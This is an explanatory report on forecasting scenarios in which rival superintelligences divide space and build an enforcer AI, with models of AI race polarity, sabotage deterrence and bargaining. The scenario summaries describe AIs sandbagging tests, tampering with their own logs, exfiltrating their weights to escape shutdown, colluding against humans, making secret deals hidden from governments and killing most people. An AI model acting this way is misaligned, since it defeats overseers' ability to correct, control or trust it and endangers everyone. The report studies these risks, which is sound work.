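# If rival AIs divided the universe: how a world of several powerful AIs could still go badly for humans

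## The scenario and the ideas behind it

Several AI forecasters have described a future in which very capable AIs, nominally serving rival countries, make a deal with each other instead of going to war. The AIs agree on how to divide outer space, and together they design a new AI to enforce the agreement. In one version, all humans die. In two others, humans survive and live well, but part of the universe they might have settled goes to AIs that don't care about them.

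The AIs in these stories are *superintelligences*, meaning they are much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. How they use that ability depends on their goals. An *aligned* AI pursues what its makers intended, and a *misaligned* AI pursues something else. Misalignment is a concern because developers train a large neural network and hope it learns the right goals, rather than writing the goals in directly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can list the behaviour it wants in a document but has no way to check whether the training worked. An AI is also always aligned to somebody in particular. One that faithfully serves the American government counts as aligned, but people in China might still have every reason to fear it.

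In a *unipolar* world, a single AI or power can overrule all others. The opposite is a *multipolar* world, which Raemon and Dakara define in *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. The term is more useful in a slightly stricter sense, where several AIs, or several powers that command AIs, hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. Researchers have given such worlds less attention than unipolar ones. Beren Millidge, in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), calls the case of many competing AIs "still fairly underexplored". He thinks the task is at least clear with one dominant AI (solve alignment), but that nobody has much idea what would happen with many.

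In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *singleton* to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify.

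A moral code could also count as a singleton. Bostrom imagines one that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to others who follow it. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can monitor each other well enough, the holdouts do better by joining, and eventually the code governs everyone. A singleton can contain an enormous variety of agents with separate goals, and a machine singleton might stay almost invisible in daily life while it enforces a few background conditions.

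A binding treaty among AIs fits this description. Suppose two superintelligences divide space between them and build a third to police the boundary. The treaty turns a multipolar world into a singleton because it creates an agency that allocates territory and that neither party can overrule, even though the two parties still want different things and each runs its own part. Bostrom also thinks that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge. Other writers call such permanence *lock-in*. It would make the terms of a founding deal especially important, because there might never be a chance to renegotiate them.

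### Three written versions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story with two endings. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the story, the leading American company is a fictional one called OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is called DeepCent. During 2027 OpenBrain hands more and more of its research to its own AIs, and by September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is also *adversarially misaligned*, meaning that it has goals of its own and deliberately works against the company to reach them. Above all, it tries to make the next model loyal to Agent-4 rather than to OpenBrain's rules.

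Signs of this appear when an older model adds random noise to copies of Agent-4 and the copies do better on some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 had been underperforming on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover in contexts that don't call for them. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October 2027 a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story branches depending on what they choose.

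In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of most of the American government. Early in 2028 the Chinese model DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals, and the two AIs agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrible weapons, and both countries fill up with robot factories and drones.

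In 2029 the AIs propose a way out, in which America and China retire their AIs and replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will supposedly want both nations (and everyone else) to flourish. The public gets a peace treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the deal as a real compromise, but one between the two misaligned AIs, since Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both and has no rival left. It waits until mid-2030, when the robot economy has run out of other places to expand, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons released in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies. In this version the two AIs don't divide space into percentage shares, because they combine their goals in a single successor.

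The "slowdown" ending starts with the opposite vote, also 6–4. OpenBrain cuts the link between the copies of Agent-4, questions them in isolation until their stories contradict each other, and shuts Agent-4 down. It rebuilds with a design that reasons in readable English and loses its lead as a result. To compensate, the President merges other American AI projects into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. By April 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-4, an aligned superintelligence, although the humans have to take its alignment partly on trust because other AIs wrote most of the tests. Competition kept DeepCent from slowing down, and its DeepCent-2 is misaligned. American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts this. Beijing suspects a trick and runs the tests the Americans propose on its own machines. DeepCent-2 passes, but it may well have faked the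 result.

In July DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 without its government's knowledge. It says that it does not care about China at all and wants to go on gathering resources and pursuing research tasks forever, and it asks for an offer. Safer-4 and America are the stronger side, so Safer-4 gets the property rights to "most" of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. The scenario gives no exact figure, but DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for an extra few percent. Consensus-1 appears again, this time to enforce a treaty, and runs on new chips that can run nothing else.

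Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, a peace treaty acceptable to both sides. Two years later protests break out in China, the government's own AI systems sabotage the crackdown, and a bloodless coup supported by drones leads to elections. Countries join a federal world government that carries the United Nations name but is obviously controlled by the United States, and people begin to settle the solar system.

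"Humans get most of space" needs a qualification even here. An Oversight Committee of roughly ten to twenty executives and officials controls the American AI. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues treat it as plausible that the committee hands this power to democratic institutions, and also plausible that it keeps the power for good. An AI aligned to a committee could leave most of humanity with very little say over humanity's share of space.

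The third version is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It changes two main assumptions. Three American companies are now within a month of each other in AI development, and Agent-4 does not accept being switched off. It also makes alignment slightly easier, has the American government cope somewhat better, and gives the AIs' powers of persuasion a larger part.

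Agent-4 expects to be found out, so it quietly lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. At DeepCent, Agent-4 allies with the Chinese model there and helps it grow into Deep-2. Meanwhile, another American company, Elaris Labs, has built the aligned Elara-3. The US government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to examine each other. Elara-3 detects Agent-4's deception, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs and casts enough suspicion on Elara-3 that human scientists find the result ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway.

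DeepCent then decides to freeze its stolen copies too, but before they are fully shut down, Agent-4 smuggles its weights out to a handful of cryptocurrency-mining farms and regional cloud services. In November it publishes the weights and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. In December 2027 Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Agent-4 and Deep-2 now have large stocks of weapons within reach, but they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world and expect to lose their edge soon. They offer to let Elara-3 do as it likes with Earth if it shares the rest of the universe.

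The three AIs agree to give 50% of space to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4 and 25% to Elara-3, which will hold its share for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 accepts so little because it is more averse to war than the other two. Consensus-1 enforces this deal too, disguised as an arms control treaty. For the first few months of 2028, governments have to switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power so that compliance with the treaty can be verified, and Consensus-1 does not run on most of the chips until the end of that year. The Chinese government falls in this version too. Humanity settles the galaxies but, as the AI Futures Project puts it, remains "forever foreclosed from three-fourths of its potential".

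| Version | Who bargains | Who is aligned | The split | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Agent-5 (American) and DeepCent-2 (Chinese) | Neither | No shares; Consensus-1 pursues the goals of both | Consensus-1 kills them in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Safer-4 (American) and DeepCent-2 (Chinese) | Safer-4 | "Most" of space to Safer-4, the rest to DeepCent-2 | They survive under an American-led world government; DeepCent-2 sells out the Chinese government |
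| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Elara-3 (American), Deep-2 (Chinese) and Agent-4 (in use by over a dozen states) | Elara-3 | 50% to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, 25% to Elara-3 and its human allies | They survive under an American-led world government and lose three quarters of space |

Whether humans survive depends on whether any party to the deal wants them to. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth, so it gives Earth up for little in return when Safer-4 asks, but in the race ending no party asks. Humans who relied on a misaligned AI lose in every case, and the American government in the race ending is as deceived as the Chinese government is in all three endings. Strength alone does not determine how space is divided. Safer-4 is the stronger party and takes most of it, while Elara-3 and the United States would probably win a war but still end up with a quarter.

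All three stories end with Consensus-1 as what Bostrom calls a singleton. The American-led world government in the two milder endings does not qualify, because Bostrom excludes a government of Earth if there are independent space colonies within its reach, and the misaligned AIs' holdings closely resemble such colonies.

### What kind of evidence this is

Nobody has watched superintelligences bargain, so these stories are closer to war games than to experimental evidence. Writing one requires choosing at each step what the parties would do next, which can expose a plan that makes no sense or a possibility that nobody had considered. It cannot show that the result is likely. A long story with many specific events is also less probable than any one of those events, however natural the story feels.

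*AI 2027* was written one period at a time up to an ending, then thrown away and started over, more than once. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. It also calls what it attempts an "impossible task" and compares it with predicting the course of a third world war.

Kokotajlo and colleagues become less confident as the story goes on. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extend trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, when AIs begin to speed up AI research, they think events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than they wrote. From the fork in October 2027 onwards, they say they are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most domains, which is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Every deal in the stories comes after that point, so the events that matter most for this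 report are the least well supported.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote the two endings of *AI 2027* in different ways. They wrote the race ending first by asking what seemed most plausible, with no particular outcome in mind. They then wrote the slowdown ending to find the most likely path from the same fork to a future where humans stay in control, and they say that it makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment. Humans end up with most of space in the slowdown ending, but this is little evidence of how probable that outcome is, because Kokotajlo and colleagues set out to find a good one. They do not recommend either course.

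Consensus-1 turns up in all three versions, but it seems fairer to count this as one idea worked through three times by overlapping groups of people than as three independent findings. The 2026 scenario took the idea from *AI 2027*, as its author admits, and Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland were heavily involved in choosing its events. The 2026 author was still surprised by the resemblance. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He does not know whether its return reflects a fact about the world or a lack of imagination. He adds that his treaty could just as well have broken down into a world war, and that he followed the branch where it holds in large part because that branch was easier to model.

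Kokotajlo comments that the upheavals and grand treaty in the 2026 story feel "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic" to him. He still takes the story seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises. He writes that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. He also concedes that the older slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 gives up without a fight when the humans decide to shut it down.

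The year in the title of *AI 2027* has caused some confusion. According to a follow-up note from November 2025, 2027 was the modal forecast for the arrival of human-level general AI at the time of publication, meaning the single most likely year. The median forecasts, meaning the years by which the odds of arrival were thought to be even, were somewhat later. The median can be later than the mode if much of the probability is spread thinly over later years.

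At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project still considered 2027 a top possibility, though not its median forecast. It saw one clear difference between the real industry and *AI 2027*, which was that several companies were competing for the lead instead of one dominating. This prompted the new scenario. The group also expected many of the same dynamics if the events came in 2030 or 2035, because the story depends more on how quickly AI improves once it can do its own research than on when this begins. A later start would therefore make the bargaining part of the story only slightly less plausible. Slower improvement would matter more, because governments would have years to notice what their AIs were doing.

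Kokotajlo has some track record as a forecaster. In August 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario in which he anticipated export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, among other things, though his team says he also got many things wrong. His successes concern technology and industry, so they are not much of a guide to how two superintelligences would treat each other.

*AI 2027 Response* calls the cooperation between Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI implausible, given how unequal the two are and how difficult any negotiation would be. It also objects that *AI 2027* overlooks the other large American companies. The 2026 scenario partly addresses the complaint about missing companies, but the complaint about unequal power is harder to answer. In the race ending, DeepCent-2 is only "mildly superhuman" in early 2028, and by the middle of that year Agent-5 is far beyond human genius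 in every field. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the AIs did not want to have to fight each other, but they do not explain why the stronger one could not simply have won.

The scenario leaves several questions open. Would a race really end with several AIs of comparable strength, when a lead of a few months might let one of them overrule the rest? If it did, why would they bargain, and why would an aligned AI accept only a quarter of space? The parties in these stories do not trust each other at all, so something other than trust has to make the deal hold, and present AIs may or may not show any talent for this kind of cooperation. It is also unclear what half of space would be, physically, or how much losing it should trouble people who live on one planet. What claim would humans have in such a deal, particularly those whose government had backed the wrong AI? Humans might also lose their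 place without any deal, if AIs outcompeted them. And would a world with one powerful AI be any safer for them than a world with many?

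## Whether a race leaves one power or several

Two AIs can divide space between them only if neither has already defeated the other. A race could end with one side holding a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. If the leader uses that advantage, the world becomes unipolar and the leader has no rival left to bargain with. Several powers survive if no side gets that far ahead, or if one does but doesn't use the advantage.

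Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that a country that is almost certain to win a war could still hold back because it would lose too much. It would lose trade with the rival and divert resources from its own growth, and a few surviving nuclear missiles could destroy some of its cities. He reserves the term *overwhelming* strategic advantage for a lead that makes victory certain and keeps the winner's losses small. Elara-3 holds back in this way in the 2026 scenario.

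### What a lead of a few months is worth

The value of a lead measured in months depends on how fast capability is growing. Suppose capability is a single quantity that doubles every D months. A leader that is L months ahead is then 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. With a four-month lead, the leader is 1.26 times as capable if capability doubles yearly, 2 times if it doubles every four months, and 16 times if it doubles monthly.

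| Capability doubles every | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.26 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 1.19 times | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 16 times | 128 times |

In the 2026 scenario, the three American companies are at most one month apart. Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

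Doubling times could shrink a lot once AIs do most of the work of improving AI. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, quotes an example from Bostrom in which a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. The project takes nine months to reach a crossover point, where the AI starts contributing more to its own improvement than its developers do, and only three more to finish. A rival that starts six months later reaches the crossover in month 15, three months after the leader has finished. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

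Capability isn't one number. An AI can be far ahead of its rival at writing software and no better at planning a war or winning over a president. Doubling an AI's test score doesn't double its power, and an AI with few chips, factories or weapons might lose to a less intelligent one that has plenty. The 16 in the table is therefore a poor guide to who would win a fight, but it does show why the same four months could be unimportant today and decisive later.

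Fast growth also can't go on forever. Suppose that capability follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, doubling every month at first but leveling off at 1,000 times its starting level, and that the follower is four months behind the leader on the same curve. Five months after the leader starts, it is about 15 times as capable as the follower. The ratio falls to about 8 after ten months and 1.4 after fifteen, and after twenty the two are within 2% of each other. A follower that gets through the steep part of the curve can end up nearly equal to the leader while still four months behind. Nobody knows where such a ceiling would be, or whether AIs would get near it before the race was over.

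### The argument of *The Polarity Problem*

Even a leader with a huge advantage needs time to act on it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the first power-seeking AI to become strong enough would want to disable any rival that could later get in its way. The rival would expect this and prepare a defence, so its survival would depend on whether it finished in time.

Their basic model has four quantities. *Takeoff time* (TT) is how long an AI needs before it is free to act and able to plan an attack or a defence, and it is the same for both AIs. *Lag time* (LT) is how much later the second AI starts. *Attack time* (AT) and *defence time* (DT) are how long it takes to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The leader can strike at TT + AT, counting from its own start, and the follower is safe at LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so the leader wins if

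AT < LT + DT

A follower can survive only if the lag plus the time it needs to defend itself is shorter than the time the leader needs to attack. If the lag alone is longer than the attack, the leader strikes before the follower can begin to defend itself. The leader also wins if defence takes longer than attack, even when there is no lag.

In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days and a defence that takes half as long might give a 92% probability to cases where the leader is bound to win. The chance of a single power is then at least 92%, because the remaining 8% covers cases that could go either way. But if the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack 30 and a defence 3, with little uncertainty about each, the chance is only about 0.3%.

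These figures are illustrations, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that attack will be faster than defence. They argue that if a hacker and a defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they have probably found different flaws, so the attack succeeds. With enough effort, a defender might find and fix nearly all of its flaws, which could give defence the advantage. Superintelligences would presumably make that effort, so the argument seems weaker for them than for today's hackers, although a follower under attack might not have time to check everything.

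Contrary to Bostrom, the speed of takeoff has no effect on the result in this model, because takeoff time cancels out. This conclusion depends on the assumption that timing alone decides whether an attack succeeds, however capable the two sides are. That assumption is hard to accept when the leader is 16 times as capable as its rival, because the leader could probably plan its attack faster and break through defences that would stop an equal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that the speed of takeoff could matter if the odds of winning depend on relative capability.

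The leader also has to want to attack. If p is its estimate of the chance of success, and u is how much it values each outcome, it attacks when

p × u(win) + (1 − p) × u(fail) > u(no attack)

Suppose a win is worth 100 to the leader, leaving the rival alone is worth 60, and a failed attack is worth 50. The leader will then attack if its chance of success is above 20%. If retaliation would make a failed attack worth 0, the leader will attack only if its chance is above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders to attack in nearly all cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

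Two complications make a race more likely to leave several powers. An AI that isn't sure it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because an unseen rival might strike first. And a leader with many rivals has to beat all of them to rule alone. If it had an independent 90% chance against each of five rivals, its chance of beating all five would be only 59%. The model leaves out bargaining, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think would often fail because neither AI could trust the other to keep its word.

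### How close the race is now

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones. American companies could therefore produce several superintelligences even if China fell far behind. Whether they would count as separate powers depends partly on the US government, which could merge the companies, as the President does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

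Other estimates of the Chinese lag are mostly similar. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives three to six months. In late November 2026, Ahmed reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch's average, because American companies often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

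Some figures make the race look much closer. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the performance gap in June 2026, down from 9% in May. In October, the state-run China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages don't necessarily conflict with a lag of several months, because when the best models already get most of a test right, a trailing developer can come within a few points of them and still need months to match them on harder work.

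*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that estimates of a lead in months normally measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. For example, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares China's best models with American ones from six and a half months earlier. For a race, it matters more how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which depends on chips and on what the follower can learn from the leader.

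Chips give the United States its biggest advantage. Qian finds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none of China's supposed strengths in talent, electricity and data makes up for a shortage of advanced chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it can't use the extra power for computing without the chips. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

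The top American companies have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese rivals. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but that *distillation*, which means training one AI model on another's answers to prompts, cuts the lead by half. The evidence behind the estimate is thin, but Chinese companies are certainly distilling on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the US Senate about an Anthropic report that three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that five firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

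Hindustan Times compares the followers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can keep up with the boat but never overtake it. American companies are now trying to stop the followers from distilling their models. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. It thinks that stopping distillation and tightening export controls on chips could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason to treat its estimate with some caution. If capability doubled every four months, such a lead would make the American models 8 to 64 times as capable as the followers' models.

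Distillation is only one way followers benefit from being behind. They can also buy last year's training data cheaply, read about methods that already work, or steal secrets. Stealing the best model's weights would wipe out a software lead at once. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. But a thief with fewer chips than the leader could run fewer copies of the stolen model and do less research with them.

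tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the abilities that Chinese companies develop on their own from those they get from American chips, models and ideas. They want to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. It also seems worth asking what it would be if the leader stopped releasing its best models. A company on the verge of superintelligence might well do that, and its rivals would then have nothing new to distil just when each month counted most. The lag could grow from about seven months towards the thirteen that computing power alone would predict.

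### Deterrence by sabotage

A follower that can't catch up might still hold the leader back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states would sabotage any rival that came close to dominating the world through AI. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would have reason to act whether its rival kept control of a superintelligence or lost control of it, because either outcome would be a threat. If every government knows this, none should dare to try for dominance.

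A state that wanted to sabotage a rival's AI project would first spy on it. It could then have insiders or hackers secretly spoil training runs, so that the finished model performs poorly and nobody knows why. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres' cooling systems or power supply, then bomb the data centres themselves, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence would be very hard. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still get in.

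Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff would have to be actively maintained. They want governments to agree on which acts count as which level of escalation, to place data centres far from cities, and to let inspectors check that a site isn't training a dangerous new model. AIs might carry out these inspections, since an AI could report whether a site complies without revealing the site's secrets. The standoff would postpone superintelligence, but they don't intend it to last for decades.

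Delaney breaks the proposal into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the country that threatens sabotage. The first is that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. The second is that China would then sabotage American AI seriously enough to delay it by at least six months, and the third is that the United States would back down. He gives these claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, so the probability of all three is about 25%.

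China might not foresee the danger of a decisive US lead in AI, because many influential people there doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. A sudden breakthrough could also leave China no time to react, while very slow progress might never give the United States such a lead. Sabotage therefore makes most sense if the takeoff lasts months or years. The danger is also uncertain, because even a superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear missile, and dozens of surviving missiles could be enough to protect China.

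It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a company can enlarge its training runs a little at a time without crossing an obvious line. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO never responded. China could also make its limits clear by starting with minor sabotage.

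Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's research, which would look harmless from outside, and they doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop the research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's data centres.

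The United States might also carry on in underground or widely scattered data centres instead of giving in. Delaney answers that a few large sites currently hold most of the computing power, and that moving it would give China time to catch up. China could also claim to have hidden malicious code in American models, which might make the US military afraid to use them. These replies seem to show that sabotage could delay the leader by some months. They are much weaker evidence that the leader would stop, and a rival seven months behind might need more than a short delay.

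### Which conditions favour one power

A single power is more likely if AIs speed up their own improvement so much that their capability doubles every month or two, and if the leader can keep its models and chips to itself. The leader also benefits if attacks are quick, if a failed attack would do it little harm, and if it knows that it is ahead. Several powers are more likely if progress slows before anyone attacks, if followers stay close by stealing or distilling the leader's models, and if there are many followers. Strong defences, nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, and a credible threat of sabotage give the followers more time. A leader that dislikes war may leave its rivals standing even when it could defeat them.

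On present figures, the likely outcome depends on which rivals are racing. China's seven-month lag makes the American leader only about 3.4 times as capable if capability doubles every four months, but seven months is a very long time in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. If the lag persisted, an American superintelligence that could carry out a successful attack in less than seven months would beat a Chinese one, however good the Chinese defences were. American companies that are only weeks apart would have a much better chance of surviving each other, unless their government merged them first. The attack time is the least certain number, because nobody has any experience of how long a superintelligence would need to disarm a nuclear-armed state, or whether it could do so.

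## Why rival AIs might bargain instead of fighting

If a race does leave several AIs with comparable power, they would have a reason to make a deal, though nothing would force them to. They want the same matter and energy for different purposes, and a war would settle who gets it but destroy some of it. Both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would end in.

### Fearon's bargaining model

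Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), an influential paper in political science, turns this idea into a simple model. Two parties, A and B, dispute one unit of something, such as all the resources in space. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. War costs them c_A and c_B, in the same units. On average, A can therefore expect p − c_A from a war and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. These amounts are their *fallbacks*, and neither will accept a deal that is worth less. If x is A's share, both sides prefer the deal to a war when

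p − c_A < x < p + c_B

This interval is the *bargaining range*. Its width is the total value that the war would use up or destroy, so whenever that total is above zero, some deal is better for both sides than fighting.

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.7, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A's fallback is then 0.6 and B's is 0.2, so both prefer a split to war if it gives A between 0.6 and 0.8. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If A gets x, this product is (x − 0.6)(0.8 − x), which is largest when x is 0.7. If war would reduce A's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1, the range would stretch from 0.4 to 0.8 and Nash's solution would give A 0.6. A side that would lose more from fighting gets less, even if it is just as likely to win.

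Under the model, a much weaker party can expect little from a bargain. If A has a 99% chance of winning a war and each side would lose 1% of what is in dispute by fighting, B can get at most 2% in a bargain. That makes Agent-5's compromise with the much weaker DeepCent-2 in *AI 2027* look rather generous. For this reason, Goldstein limits his use of the model in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to parties of roughly similar power. Humans don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill, and superintelligences could treat humans the same way.

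### Why a stronger side might accept less

These figures rest on the assumption that half of space is half as good as all of it. A *risk-averse* party would rather have half for certain than a 50% chance of everything. Suppose A values a share x at √x, so that a quarter of space is worth half as much to it as the whole. If we leave out the costs of war for now, fighting gives A a 0.7 chance of everything, which is worth 0.7 to it. A certain share is worth more than that if √x > 0.7, so A will accept any share above 0.49, even though it would probably win a war.

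This helps to explain why Elara-3, the aligned AI in the 2026 scenario, settles for 25% when it is the stronger side. The AI Futures Project says it is averse to war and, like the humans it represents, averse to risk. Both reasons are necessary at these odds, because risk aversion alone would only lower the smallest share it would accept to 49%. If war also reduces its payoff by 0.2, on a scale where all of space is worth 1, the expected value of fighting drops to 0.5. A 25% share is worth the same to it (√0.25 = 0.5), so it would just about accept that share.

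The least a party will accept isn't what it should expect to get, though. In the table, A's chance of winning stays at 0.7 and B is *risk-neutral*, meaning it cares only about the average outcome.

| How A values its share | Cost of war to A and B | Least A accepts | Most B will grant A | Nash's solution for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.1 and 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| √x | none | 49% | 70% | 59% |
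| √x | 0.2 and 0.1 | 25% | 80% | 50% |
| √x | 0.75 and 0.1 | 0% | 80% | 25% |

Nash's solution would give Elara-3 a quarter only if it considered war slightly worse than peacefully giving up all of space. This isn't absurd for an AI that cares about human lives and gets to keep Earth anyway. Its aversion to war probably matters more than its aversion to risk. In the story, the two misaligned AIs put their chance of a takeover at only 10%. If Elara-3 won whenever they failed, risk aversion alone would still leave it holding out for 81%.

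The United States' opponents are closer to risk-neutral than it is. They expect it to make them irrelevant if they wait, and they value whole galaxies enough to risk annihilation for them. This gives them a strong bargaining position against an opponent that fears war.

Rival AIs can also gain from bargaining when they want different things. Suppose Elara-3 assigns 60 of its 100 points to Earth and 40 to the rest of space, while Deep-2 assigns 1 to Earth and 99 to the rest. If they split everything in half, each gets 50 points. If Elara-3 instead takes Earth and a quarter of the rest, it gets 70 and Deep-2 gets about 74. Deep-2 loses little by giving up Earth, so a deal that divides space unequally can be better for both. Two AIs that both wanted only distant matter couldn't make this trade, though they would still avoid the losses of a war.

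Agent-4 and Deep-2 also have to divide the remaining 75%, and they agree on a 2:1 split in Deep-2's favor. According to the AI Futures Project, Deep-2 gets more because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any state that uses Agent-4. If neither AI could get anything without the other, Nash's solution would give them 37.5% each. The 2:1 split makes sense only if Deep-2 would do considerably better than Agent-4 without the alliance.

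### What makes bargaining fail

Human wars are destructive too, yet they happen. Fearon thinks rational leaders can end up fighting for two main reasons. They may have secrets about their strength that they can't credibly share, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein applies these ideas to a war between humans and AIs that are roughly as powerful as humans, so some of his points change when both sides are AIs.

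Secrets can prevent a bargain. Suppose A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning a war and B thinks it has a 0.6 chance. If each would lose 0.1 of the total by fighting, A won't accept less than 0.6 and B won't accept less than 0.5. Those shares add up to more than there is to divide, so they fight. Two perfectly rational parties with the same information should agree on the odds, so at least one of them must know something the other doesn't. Telling the other side often doesn't help, because each side has a reason to exaggerate.

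In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had told Russia its plan of attack, the plan would have been less likely to work.

Goldstein expects this problem to be worse with AIs. Test scores don't show how likely an AI is to win a war, developers can't see how their AIs reach decisions, and there are no earlier AI wars to learn from. He also worries that humans and AIs would analyse the same evidence differently. That seems less of a problem for two AIs that learned from similar data, and they may have better ways to share secrets. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), Clifton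 suggests that AIs could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report only the information a deal requires. Japan could have used something like this to prove its chance of winning without revealing its plan. But Clifton warns that AIs might be able to start a destructive war before they can build such tools, or might fall behind while building them.

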